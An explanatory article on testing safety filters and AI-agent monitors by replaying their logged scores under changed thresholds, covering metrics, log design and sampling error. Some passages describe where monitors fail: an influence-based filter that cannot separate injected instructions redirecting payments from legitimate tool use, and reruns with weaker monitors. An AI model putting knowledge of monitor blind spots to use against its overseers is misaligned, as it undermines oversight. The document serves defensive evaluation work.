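# Evaluating a safety filter by replaying its recorded judgments

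## What does it mean to replay a safety filter's judgments?

A safety filter allows, blocks or sends for review each input, output or action of an online service or an AI model. Social platforms use such filters on posts and messages, and chatbot companies use them on users' prompts and the model's answers. Many filters work in two steps. First, a model assesses the item and returns a judgment, often a number that rises with the chance or severity of a violation. Then a fixed rule turns that judgment into an action. An operator who has saved the judgments can later apply a changed rule to them without calling the model again. This is called a replay, and it lets the operator see how a proposed rule would have handled, say, last month's traffic before the rule affects anyone.

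### One message through the filter

Suppose a player writes "I know where you park" in a game's chat. The filter sends the message to the judge, which is a model together with its prompt and settings. The prompt contains the written policy, which defines what counts as a threat. The judge returns a score of 0.72. The decision policy, the rule used in the second step, has two thresholds. It blocks messages that score 0.90 or above, sends other messages that score 0.60 or above to review, and allows the rest, so this message goes to a human moderator.

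Suppose the moderators complain that their queue is too long, and the operator considers raising the review threshold to 0.75. The operator can tell from the stored score of 0.72 that the message would then have gone through without review. But if the operator instead rewrites the written policy so that veiled threats count as threats, the operator has to call the judge again, because the judge gave the 0.72 under the old wording. People call both of these "the policy", but a replay can test only changes to the decision policy, such as the threshold.

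Commercial filters add parts to this scheme but keep its basic structure. Moderation API (2026), a company whose software screens content for online platforms, lets its customers write rules that combine the judge's output with other facts, such as the author's standing or the language of the post. The product has several classifiers, which it calls policies, one each for toxicity, illicit content and so on. According to the company, each classifier returns a probability, a threshold turns that probability into a flag, and a severity score sums up how problematic the item is. The system then checks the customer's rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it uses two thresholds on the severity score to decide whether to allow, review or reject the item. Everything after the classifiers is comparison and if-then logic, which an ordinary computer can repeat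 over a large log with very little computation.

### Where the scores come from

A classifier trained on labelled examples usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can be used directly as a score. A language model outputs words, but it first computes a probability for each candidate word, and that probability can also serve as a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety classifiers to local languages, describes the usual method for Llama Guard, a family of language models that Meta trained to label text. The model's first token (a word or piece of a word) is either "safe" or "unsafe". If that token has probability *p*, the score is *p* for "unsafe" and 1 − *p* for "safe", so a message labelled "safe" with probability 0.8 scores 0.2. This counts all the remaining probability as "unsafe", which is a fair approximation for a model that almost always answers with one of the two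 words.

Other judges return grades. An operator can prompt a general-purpose language model to write out a severity grade from 0 to 7, and many ready-made services return something similar. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, had to convert labels such as Low, Medium and High, or integers from 0 to 7, into numerical scores before it could compare these services with models that expose token probabilities. Replaying grades allows only a coarse comparison of thresholds, because a threshold can divide a scale from 0 to 7 in only seven places. If a judge returns only a verdict, there is no threshold to change, but a replay can still vary what the filter does with each verdict.

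### How to measure a threshold

Suppose the filter scores 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and flags every message that scores 0.60 or above. It flags 80 of the harmful messages and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The standard measures can be calculated from these counts.

- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The true-positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
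- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 of 278, or about 29%.
- The operating point is the pair of false-positive and true-positive rates at a given threshold: here 2% and 80%. At a threshold of 0.90 the same judge might flag 33 harmless and 50 harmful messages, which gives 0.33% and 50%.

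The filter's precision is only 29%, even though it wrongly flags just one harmless message in fifty, because the base rate of harmful messages is low. If 1,000 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the filter would produce 800 correct flags and 180 false ones at the same operating point, and its precision would be 82%. Precision measured on a test set with a high proportion of harmful messages is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic.

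Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a harmful message with a harmless one, and the harmful message scores higher in three of them, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores leaves AUROC at 0.75, but a threshold of 0.60 then flags no messages instead of three.

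Papers on safety classifiers often use AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall, instead of the related AUROC. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) pairs AUPRC with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. AUPRC measures how well a model ranks items. An operator needs a measure like F1, which shows how well the model performs at a chosen threshold, because a live filter always runs at one.

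Two filters can have nearly the same threshold-free score but catch different shares of harmful items at a given false-positive rate. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports an area under the curve of 0.824 for the original 7B version of Llama Guard and 0.826 for the later 3-8B version. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original caught 22% of harmful items and the later model caught 32%. At a rate of 0.1%, the original caught more, 6.8% against 3.3%, so the better model depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

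The same threshold can also be stricter for one judge than for another. *Llama Guard* (2023) compared five filters on prompts, all at a threshold of 0.5, because some of them didn't provide the probabilities needed for a threshold-free measure. Llama Guard had a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.864. OpenAI's moderation service had nearly the same precision, 0.874, but a recall of only 0.250. The test set was Llama Guard's own, which probably gave it an advantage, but 0.5 was still a far stricter threshold for OpenAI's scores than for Llama Guard's.

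### Replay and its neighbours

In a replay, the operator applies the current decision policy *D* and the candidate policy *D′* to each stored judgment and lists the items on which they disagree, called the changed set. These are the items for which *D*(*s*, *x*) ≠ *D′*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is the item's score and *x* is the other recorded facts about it. In the example above, suppose 120 of the 278 flagged messages score at least 0.60 but below 0.75. Raising the review threshold to 0.75 moves exactly those 120 from review to allow, and a moderator could read them all in an afternoon.

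Operators have three other ways of trying out a change. Each exercises more of the system than a replay does, at a higher price.

| Method | What runs | New model calls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The decision policy, on past items | None | Storing the judgments beforehand |
| Re-scoring | The judge and the decision policy, on past items | At least one per stored item | Model fees |
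| Shadow running | The new filter, on live traffic, with no power to act | At least one per live item if the judge is new | Model fees and waiting time |
| Live trial | The whole system, including users' reactions | Those of normal operation | Mistakes that fall on real users |

Moderation API has a replay feature called Simulate, which runs draft rules against a channel's recent history and shows how many items they would allow, review or reject, and how those counts differ from what actually happened. It also has a "shadow flag", which runs a new classifier on live traffic, without affecting users, to preview how it would score items. Moderation API is right to separate this from Simulate, which previews how the rules would route items.

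These totals can hide changes, though. If a draft rule moves forty items from review to allow and forty others from allow to review, the totals stay the same even though the changed set contains eighty items. txfence's *Replay & Backtesting*, the guide to a small developer tool that checks cryptocurrency transactions, separates changes by direction instead. Its sample output shows 18 changes among 1,240 logged actions: 12 new rejections, 3 new approvals and 3 rejections for a different reason.

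Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a form of shadow running in Bedrock Guardrails, called detect mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that in this mode the filter assesses content and returns what it found but takes no action. AWS gives the example of a filter at strength HIGH, which blocks even content that the judge marks as violent with LOW confidence. It advises customers who find this too strict to lower the strength and repeat the evaluation. If the strength setting only moves the cut-off applied to the recorded confidence, customers don't need to repeat the evaluation, because they already have the confidence for every item and can replay the judgments at the lower strength.

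Replay can be much faster than shadow testing. Checkout.com, a payment processor, lets merchants test fraud rules either way. According to its guide, *Upgrade to Pro*, a replay takes minutes, while shadow testing takes between 24 hours and three months.

Vendors do not use these terms consistently. Stream, which sells chat and moderation software, has a feature called Replay that is re-scoring in the terms used here. In Stream's *Evaluations*, a customer assembles up to 1,000 items, often a sample of recent production content, and Replay sends each one through live moderation again under the configuration that originally applied to it. Language models and image checks all run again, and Stream bills every run at production rates. The name is misleading about both the cost and the possible causes of a changed result. When an item's result changes in such a run, the cause may be an edited rule,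 a changed prompt or a changed model. A replay of stored judgments never runs the judge, so the judge cannot be the cause.

### The same practice outside AI safety

Administrators of computer systems face a similar problem when they withdraw a permission, because doing so might disrupt someone's work. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that retrieves the access attempts of the last 90 days, replays them under both the current and the proposed policy, and reports only the differences. Access is decided entirely by rules, without a model's judgment, so a replay can in principle cover the whole decision.

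Google Cloud includes the first of those two runs, even though the log already shows what happened, because the policy may have changed during the 90 days. Comparing the new proposal with the historical outcomes would then attribute the effects of older edits to the proposal. Moderation API's Simulate compares a draft with what actually happened, so its results can have this problem if someone changed the rules during the period. Google Cloud's tool marks a result as unknown when, for example, a policy contains a condition that the tool cannot evaluate or the person running it lacks permission to see a group's members. The tool fails outright if the log holds more than 5,000 attempts.

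Fraud screening most closely resembles the two-step safety filter. Checkout.com's models give each payment a risk score from 0 to 100, which the merchant's rules can use in deciding whether to accept the payment, decline it or require further authentication. Its backtesting, the payment industry's word for a replay, reuses the historical scores without recalculating them. As in Google Cloud's tool, both the live and the test rules run over the old payments. However, according to *Upgrade to Pro*, the replay uses today's lists of blocked and trusted customers, not those from the original date. The replay also starts counters for rules such as "three different cards within one hour" from zero at the beginning of the chosen period, so such rules will tend to undercount at first.

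Lithic, a card-payment infrastructure company, is stricter about counters and generally does not support backtests of rules that depend on them (*Backtesting Authorization Rules*). It also tests each rule in isolation, so the results leave out any interaction with other rules active at the time. Stripe, another payment company, can show a merchant how many past payments matching a draft rule were later disputed or refunded. It has no such record for payments it blocked, so when a draft rule would let them through, it asks the merchant to review the matches by hand.

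In one case, Wikipedia's volunteers did the checking. Automoderator, a Wikimedia Foundation tool, uses a model to score edits and reverts any that score above what its developers call "a community-configurable threshold". The foundation wanted editors to try the model before it built the tool. Its staff wrote in *Create a tool to enable community testing of Automoderator* that there was no point in going on unless editors were confident the model would catch a substantial amount of vandalism at an acceptable false-positive rate. The staff also hoped to test different settings for deciding which edits to revert.

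Automoderator's developers declined the request for a dedicated testing tool and used a spreadsheet. Lo and Walton (2024) recount in *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* that any user could compare their own judgments of edits with Automoderator's before full deployment. This comparison went further than a changed set does because it put a human opinion beside each automated decision, although Lo and Walton caution that people who answer such invitations are self-selected. Each Wikipedia then had to ask for the tool before it could run there. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Moderator Tools/Automoderator* dates the first live use to June 2024, on Turkish Wikipedia. It advises communities to begin at a high caution level, where the tool reverts fewer edits and makes fewer mistakes, and to lower the level gradually.

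## What must the log contain?

An exact replay needs a log of every input the candidate decision policy uses, which may include inputs the current policy doesn't use. Suppose a filter uses only the score, and the operator wants to try a lower threshold for accounts less than a week old. A log of scores is enough to reproduce the filter's past decisions, but the operator can't replay the new rule on it because it doesn't include account ages.

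If the log holds the score *s* and the other facts *x* as they stood at the moment of the decision, *D′*(*s*, *x*) is exactly what the candidate would have decided. If a value is missing, the result may still be certain. For example, a message that scores 0.95 exceeds both thresholds, whatever the age of the account. If the missing value could change the result, the replay should report the result as unknown, as Google Cloud's tool does, and not fill in a default.

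A replay needs only the facts that bear on the decision. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents (models that act through software tools) may do, points out that a replay doesn't have to reconstruct the outside world.

### What each field is for

| Field | Example | What the operator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score for each category | threats 0.72, spam 0.10 | Try other thresholds |
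| Verdict and status | "unsafe", or "no usable answer" | Tell a judgment from a failed call |
| Facts that rules consult | account age 3 days, one earlier warning | Replay any rule that reads them |
| Judge version | the exact model release | Know whether one model produced all the scores |
| Prompt hash | a short fingerprint of the prompt's text | Notice that someone edited the written policy |
| Decoding settings | temperature 0 (no deliberate randomness) | Re-score items under the same conditions |
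| Decision-policy version | rules, version 12 | Reproduce the original decision |
| Time | 14:02:31 UTC | Put items in order and rebuild counters |
| Action taken | sent to review | Check the replay against what happened |

The log must record the judge version, the prompt hash and the decoding settings. The decision policy normally doesn't read them, but the operator needs them to know which scores belong together. If someone edited the prompt halfway through the month, for example, the same column holds scores from two different prompts. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a study of runtime checks on AI agents, Ray (2026) guards against this in one experiment by tying the stored scores to hashes of the dataset, the prompt and the model. Ray also keeps the judge's raw responses.

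Raw responses are worth keeping because a stored number isn't always a judgment. Ray's scoring judges write a number from 0 to 100, which a program divides by 100. If the output is malformed or the judge refuses to answer, the program enters 0.5. If the model provider's own content filter blocks the call, it enters 1.0. These defaults are reasonable in an experiment but would be misleading in a filter's log. A decision policy that blocks at 0.50 or above would stop every item given the default 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.51 would release all of them, and they would look like borderline cases in the changed set.

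A separate status field keeps unusable answers from being mistaken for decisions to block. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether safety filters respect an agent's permissions, records whether a judgment was correct separately from whether there was a usable decision. In its language-based tests, an operation runs only after an explicit ALLOW, so an unusable answer stops the operation even though the judge has assessed nothing.

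### Verdicts, grades and partial logs

Ray also tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a later member of the Llama Guard family, in its ordinary mode, which returns only "safe" or "unsafe". On a small hand-made set of agent actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless actions. On instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, it flagged 54% of the malicious ones and 10% of the rest. Each pair of figures is a single operating point, because these outputs include no score to which a different threshold could be applied.

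An operator who could tolerate a false-positive rate of only 5% on the AgentDojo items would have one crude option, ignoring half of the flags at random, which would cut the rates to 5% and 27% on average. Scores would probably allow a better tradeoff, because the operator could ignore the least certain flags first. Llama Guard computes a suitable score, the probability of its first token, so an operator with access to that probability can keep this option by storing it.

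If the log records grades instead of scores, the operator can test only a few thresholds. Rounding the scores can accidentally have the same effect. For example, if the log keeps one decimal, every score from 0.65 up to 0.75 becomes 0.7, and the operator can't compare thresholds of 0.68 and 0.72.

Storing only an item's highest score can make a replay's results wrong. Suppose a filter sends a message to review if it scores at least 0.60 for either harassment or threats, and one message scores 0.80 for harassment and 0.65 for threats. If the operator raised the harassment threshold to 0.85, the message would still go to review because of its threat score. But if the log holds only "harassment, 0.80", a replay that ignores the missing threat score will count the message as allowed.

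Some operators save space by logging only flagged items. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 278 of 10,000 messages at a threshold of 0.60. With those 278 records, the operator can replay a threshold of 0.75 exactly, because every message that would still be flagged is in the log. A threshold of 0.50 would also flag some of the 9,722 messages that were not logged, and the operator cannot tell from the log how many.

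A random sample of the unflagged messages lets the operator estimate how many more flags a lower threshold would produce, without storing every message. If the operator keeps one in twenty, the log grows by about 486 records. If 15 of those score at least 0.50, lowering the threshold to 0.50 would add an estimated 15 × 20 = 300 flags. The operator also has to record the sampling rate, because the estimate can't be calculated without it.

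If a system discards the items it blocks, the operator can test only stricter policies, because a more lenient policy would release some of those items. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* recommends recording rejected and escalated attempts for a different reason, which is to explain what the system refused and why.

### When a second judge never saw the item

Some filters save money by running a cheap judge on every item and an expensive judge only on the items that the first one flags as suspicious. The log then has no second score for items that the cheap judge let through. If a new threshold for the cheap judge would send some of those items to the expensive one, the replay may only give a range for the number of blocks.

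Say that a filter handles 10,000 messages. The 1,000 that score 0.40 or above with the first judge go on to the second, and the filter blocks the 150 that score 0.80 or above there. The log also shows the following:

- 230 messages scored 0.70 or above with the second judge.
- 400 of the 1,000 messages had a first score of at least 0.40 but below 0.50, and the filter blocked 20 of them.
- 600 messages had a first score of at least 0.30 but below 0.40, so the second judge never saw them.

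| Candidate change | Predicted blocks |
|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| Lower the second threshold to 0.70 | 230 |
| Raise the first threshold to 0.50 | 130 |
| Lower the first threshold to 0.30 | 150 to 750 |
| Lower both, to 0.30 and 0.70 | 230 to 830 |

The first three predictions are exact. Lowering the first threshold brings in 600 messages that have no second score, so the filter might have blocked anywhere from none to all of them. In general, if the candidate certainly blocks *k* items and *m* others lack a score needed to decide them, it blocks between *k* and *k* + *m* items.

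The operator can reduce the interval to a single value by re-scoring the 600 messages, which is much less work than re-scoring all 10,000. This works only if the second judge is still available in the same version, with the same prompt and settings.

An assumption can also narrow the interval. The filter blocked 5% of the messages with first scores between 0.40 and 0.50. If the share is no higher among messages with lower first scores, the filter would block at most 30 of the 600, and the interval shrinks to 150 to 180. This assumption is plausible when the two judges detect the same kinds of harm, but it fails if the first judge misses one kind, such as threats in slang. An operator who wants to lower the first threshold may well suspect that it does.

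The same interval arises when a filter exempts trusted accounts from judgment. A replay can't show what would happen if the operator ended the exemption, because those accounts' messages have no scores.

### Facts that change after the decision

A user's account age, number of warnings and trusted-list status all change, so the log has to record their values at the time of the decision. This is easy to get wrong. Checkout.com, for example, uses current customer lists when it replays old payments.

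Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a control layer that handles the problem more strictly. Faramesh decides whether an AI agent's proposed action may run, and its answer is PERMIT, DEFER (wait, for instance for human approval) or DENY. The answer depends on three inputs: the action *A* in a standard form, the policy *P* and the system's state *S*. The state matters because a policy can include rate limits, spending ceilings and human approvals. Faramesh writes one record per decision, with seven fields:

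- a sequence number;
- a hash of the action;
- the policy version;
- a hash of the state;
- the decision;
- the time;
- a hash of the previous record.

Fatmi calls a record complete if an auditor can do two things without access to the agent's reasoning or to the systems that carry out its actions. The auditor must be able to re-evaluate the decision and get the same answer from the same inputs, and to verify that nobody has altered the decision or its place in the order. The chain of hashes allows the second check, since changing or deleting one record breaks the link to the next.

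In Fatmi's worked example, version 12 of the policies defers a request to send an email. Replaying the same inputs under that version produces DEFER again, and replaying them under a tightened policy produces DENY.

Fatmi also writes that a replay needs no data beyond the record, which is only loosely true. Nobody can recover an action or a state from its hash. An operator can use the hash to check that a saved state is the right one, but only if someone saved the state. At 64 kilobytes of state per decision, the default size in Fatmi's tests, a million decisions take up 64 gigabytes unless the operator stores repeated states only once. The standard form of the action also leaves out the agent's stated reasons, so nobody could use it to replay a future policy that reads those reasons.

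Rules that look something up elsewhere, such as a website's reputation, are harder to replay because the answer may change. According to *Decision Logs* from Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that evaluates rules for other software, a log entry can include a cache of these lookups and their results, "Intended for use in debugging and decision replay". If an entry with its cache exceeds the upload limit, Open Policy Agent drops the cache and sends the rest, so the decisions with the largest lookups are the most likely to become impossible to replay. Fatmi recommends a design that avoids this problem, in which the engine makes no network calls while deciding and any outside information enters the state beforehand.

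Counters that depend on the filter's own decisions are even harder to replay. Suppose a rule suspends a user after three blocked messages in an hour. The stored count reflects blocks made under the old policy. A more lenient candidate would have reached a lower count, even if the user had written the same messages. The replay therefore has to go through each user's messages in order and count the candidate's blocks, so every record needs a user identifier and a time.

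The rules that apply can also depend on the time. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a rule-based control system for companies' AI agents, treats the time of evaluation, the policy version and a snapshot of the source documents as inputs to the decision. It separates the date a legal text became available from the date a provision takes effect. Otherwise a replay might judge an old action by a law that was available but not yet in effect.

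### Replaying the current policy first

Operators can test a log before relying on it by replaying the decision policy that was in force for each item and comparing the results with the recorded actions. The two should match for every item. If the software works correctly, a mismatch means that the live filter used an input that the log lacks or stores in altered form.

Suppose the replay reproduces 9,940 of 10,000 decisions. Of the 60 mismatches, 35 fall within the same two hours, because a colleague tried another threshold that afternoon without changing the version number. Another 20 come from four accounts on an exemption list that nobody logged. The last five had scores slightly below the review threshold of 0.60, so the live filter allowed them, but the log rounded their scores up to 0.60. All three gaps would have distorted the comparison with a candidate policy, and the operator can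 now repair them or exclude the affected items.

*Quipu* (2026) reports a small check of this kind. Quipu is a database that accepts or refuses proposed changes according to rules, and it keeps old versions of both its data and its rules. One rule changed during the test run. A replay of 56 earlier decisions then reproduced all 50 approvals when it used the rule and data from the time of each decision, but all 50 failed under the amended rule. If the database had kept only the latest rules, an auditor could have concluded that the software had made 50 mistakes.

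The replay could not recompute the six refusals because Quipu had stored each verdict but not the refused change. It could still confirm which rules were in force. A filter that deletes blocked messages along with their scores would have the same problem.

A log that passes this check may still lack information that a candidate policy needs. If the current policy ignores account age, for example, its replay will be perfect even if the log omits account ages. The check also can't reveal items that never reached the log, so the operator should compare the number of records with the amount of traffic.

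### Replaying more than the decision policy

Some replays also run the agent or the judge again, and these need much fuller records. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, asks whether the records of AI safety tests would allow someone to return to an agent's decision and rerun it under changed conditions, for example with a monitor that sees less. Solozobov lists six preconditions:

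1. the exact model and its version;
2. the full context of the decision, including the input, the descriptions of the agent's tools, and any relevant memory or policy state;
3. the random seed or sampling settings, or a stated limit on the randomness;
4. a specification of what the monitor saw;
5. the permissions and policy in force;
6. enough information to recreate the environment and the side effects of the agent's tools.

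Replaying the decision policy requires only the policy in force, the stored judgments, and the parts of the context that its rules use. Re-scoring also requires the judge's version, its sampling settings, and its exact input. Only rerunning the agent requires recreating the environment.

Solozobov examined four records: two public agent traces, a log from a testing framework, and an artificial example. None met the preconditions, but no record could have passed, because the released software never rates the policy information above "partial". The software also checks only some of the preconditions. A more telling finding is that all three real records included a model's name but not its exact version. Without the version, a filter's operator couldn't be sure that a single judge had produced all the scores.

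The software also averages twelve fields into a completeness score. The two public traces both got 0.458, although one had no record of what had scored the run, and the other had that record but had gaps in its messages and tool calls. An average is a poor guide to whether a run can be replayed, because a single missing input can rule out a replay even if the rest of the log is complete. Solozobov's formal definition therefore takes the lowest value among the properties that a claim depends on.

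### Privacy

A log this full also records in detail what people wrote and who they are. According to Open Policy Agent, inputs may contain usernames and passwords, which the operator must remove before uploading the log. Its log entries list the removed fields, so a replay can at least mark the affected results as unknown. Styra's *Decision Masking*, the guide to a commercial product built around the same engine, describes masking, which removes fields, and drop rules, which remove whole decisions. Dropping routine approvals would create the log of flagged items described above.

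An operator can often log a less revealing fact in place of the original, such as an account's age instead of its creation date and owner. Recording only whether the account is less than a week old would protect the user a little more, but the operator could then never test a limit of three days. The text of a message is usually the most sensitive part. A threshold replay doesn't need it, but re-scoring and reading the changed set do, so an operator might delete the text after a month and keep the scores for a year. A threshold replay of older items would still give exact counts, but nobody could read the messages behind them.

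## How are thresholds compared on stored scores, and how certain is the result?

If the log records each item's score and whether the item was harmful, an operator can calculate the operating point of every possible threshold in one pass, without replaying each threshold separately. We assume for now that moderators have labelled every item correctly and that a single unchanged judge produced all the scores.

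### One pass through the log

The procedure, called a threshold sweep, has four steps:

1. Sort the items from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Set two counters to zero, one for harmful items and one for harmless items.
3. Go down the list and add each item to the counter that matches its label.
4. After the last item with a given score, write down both counters. They show how many harmful and harmless items the filter flags when that score is the threshold.

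Suppose six messages score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The messages at 0.9 and 0.7 are harmful, and so is one of the two at 0.8. The sweep gives five operating points.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The fourth step happens only after the last item with the same score, because no threshold can separate the two messages at 0.8. Thresholds between the scores don't need to be tried either, since 0.75 flags the same messages as 0.8.

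Lowering the threshold never reduces either count, but it can raise or lower precision. Here precision falls to 67% and then rises to 75%. This matters later because some statistical methods work only for measures that move in one direction.

### Choosing by cost or by cap

The table shows five operating points for an invented log of 100,000 items, 1,000 of them harmful. The last column compares each threshold with the one above it.

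| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | False-positive rate | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 99 | 0.1% | 83.5% | – |
| 0.8 | 700 | 495 | 0.5% | 58.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 790 | 990 | 1.0% | 44.4% | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 850 | 1,980 | 2.0% | 30.0% | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 890 | 3,960 | 4.0% | 18.4% | 49.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 catches 150 more harmful items and flags 1,485 more harmless ones, which is 9.9 extra false alarms per extra catch. The overall ratio at 0.6 is only 2.3 false alarms per catch because it includes the 700 harmful items the filter already catches at 0.8, so it doesn't show the effect of lowering the threshold.

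Whether 9.9 more false alarms per extra catch is too many depends on how bad a miss is. If the operator counts one miss as *c* false alarms, the weighted error of a threshold is FP + *c* × FN, where FP is the number of harmless items flagged and FN the number of harmful items missed. With *c* = 10, the weighted error is 495 + 10 × 300 = 3,495 at a threshold of 0.8 and 1,980 + 10 × 150 = 3,480 at 0.6, so 0.6 is slightly better. But at 0.7 it is 990 + 10 × 210 = 3,090, lower than both. Moving from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 5.5 false alarms per extra catch, which is acceptable because it is less than 10, but moving from 0.7 to 0.6 adds 16.5, which is too many. An operator who compares the current threshold with a single candidate can easily overlook a better one between them.

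Few operators can state their *c*, but they can use the table to find which values of *c* would justify a given threshold. Among these five thresholds, 0.8 is the best choice only if a miss is about as bad as 2.0 to 5.5 false alarms. A moderation team may find it easier to discuss how many false alarms are as bad as one miss than to discuss which threshold to use.

Many operators instead cap the false-positive rate or the size of the review queue. If the false-positive rate is capped at 1%, the lowest permissible threshold in the table is 0.7. If the moderators can read 2,000 items, the filter can run at 0.7, where it flags 1,780, but not at 0.6, where it flags 2,830. A queue cap doesn't require labels, because it depends only on the total number of flags.

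Some selection rules weight misses against false alarms without stating the weight. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for safety classifiers, sets one threshold by the Youden index, which maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the invented log, this picks 0.5, which gives 3,960 false alarms. The index weights a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm here, because one more catch raises the true-positive rate by 1/1,000, while one more false alarm raises the false-positive rate by only 1/99,000.

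Choosing the threshold by F1 gives a very different result. In the table, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.8, where it is 0.64, and drops to 0.57 at a threshold of 0.7. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company preprint about the company's own detector of malicious prompts, chooses the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. In the invented log, this rule would select 0.8, and the operator would give up 90 catches that the cap allows.

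### Two published sweeps

*SEA-SafeguardBench* varied the thresholds of three judges to test the customary value of 0.5. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, two models trained for safety classification, F1 was highest at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Results at 0.5 can therefore make such models look considerably worse than they are. The third judge, the general-purpose model Gemma-3-it 27B, performed about the same at most thresholds and tended to flag too much.

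A threshold of 0.1 may not suit a live filter, because F1, like precision, depends on the base rate, and two of the benchmark's three parts have a balanced mix of safe and harmful items. In the invented log, which has 99,000 harmless items, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is only 0.30. If the log had 1,000 harmless items and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, F1 would be highest at 0.5, where it would reach 0.92. The benchmark gives operators a reason not to use 0.5 by default, but they have to choose a replacement using live traffic.

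A sweep can also show that no threshold is good enough. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, studied a kind of filter that scores an AI agent's proposed actions by what influenced them. The score is lower the more an action depends on outside text rather than the user's request, and the filter flags actions with low scores. This is meant to catch hidden instructions in web pages or emails. But an agent often needs outside information to do what the user asked. If the user says "send money to Alice", the agent may have to look up Alice's account number.

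Ahad and colleagues constructed 24 cases to separate these situations. In each case, they moved one necessary value, such as the account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result, without changing the action. In a matched unauthorized version, the agent did something else, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. They computed scores with two models, Llama and Gemma, and froze the scores before comparing thresholds. Each model produced 192 distinct scores. For each model, they tested 386 thresholds: every score, every gap between scores, both extremes and zero. A single threshold can divide 192 scores in at most 193 ways, so these tests covered every set of decisions a threshold could produce.

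No threshold cleanly separated authorized from unauthorized actions. When the filter flagged no harmless case, it caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with Llama's scores and 18 of 48 with Gemma's. At a threshold of zero, it caught 36 and 44, but it also flagged 30 and 35 of the 48 matched authorized actions. The problem was the order in which the scores ranked the actions, which changing the threshold can't fix. Moving the value to a tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, and on average this changed the score more than making the action unauthorized did.

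The cases were artificial, and Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct the scoring method from its published description, so the study can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Still, an operator who gets a sweep like this one should stop adjusting the threshold and instead give the filter another judge or another recorded fact, such as which recipient the user named.

### Sampling error

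The counts from a fully labelled log are exact for that log, but they give only an estimate of how the filter will do on next month's items. If the items are independent and next month's traffic resembles last month's, the usual approximate 95% interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* items is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter caught 700 of 1,000 harmful items, a true-positive rate of 70% with an interval from 67.2% to 72.8%. The false-positive rate of 0.5% comes from 99,000 items, so its interval is narrower, from 0.46% to 0.54%. The size of the whole log is therefore a poor guide to how precisely each rate is measured. If only 50 of the 100,000 items had been harmful and the filter had caught 35, the interval for the true-positive rate would run from 57% to 83%.

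The formula fails when the filter makes no mistakes, because it then gives an interval with no width. In that case the operator can use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n* when *n* independent trials produce no errors. For example, a filter that misses none of 300 harmful items may still have a miss rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of no misses is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmful items without a miss.

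This rule applies to *Beyond Red-Teaming*. Besides the threshold chosen by the Youden index, the paper sets a "pessimistic" one at the lowest score of any known harmful item. This guarantees that the filter misses nothing in the observed data, as the paper says, but new harmful items can score lower. With 300 known harmful items, the limit is again about 1%. The pessimistic threshold is also fragile, since one harmless item mislabelled as harmful could push it almost to zero.

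### Comparing two thresholds on the same items

Two thresholds applied to the same log share most of their sampling error. If last month's harmful items happened to be easy to detect, both true-positive rates will be too high. The operator should therefore estimate the difference between the rates directly instead of comparing their separate confidence intervals.

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 caught 150 more of the 1,000 harmful items, a difference of 15 percentage points, with an interval of 12.8 to 17.2 points. If the operator had measured the two thresholds on different sets of 1,000 harmful items, the interval would have been wider, from 11.4 to 18.6 points.

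The number of false alarms per additional catch is uncertain too. The changed set contains 1,635 items, of which 150, or 9.2%, are harmful. The interval for that share runs from 7.8% to 10.6%, so the true ratio could be from about 8.5 to 11.9 false alarms per catch. If the operator would accept up to 10, even 100,000 labelled items aren't enough to tell whether a threshold of 0.6 is better than 0.8.

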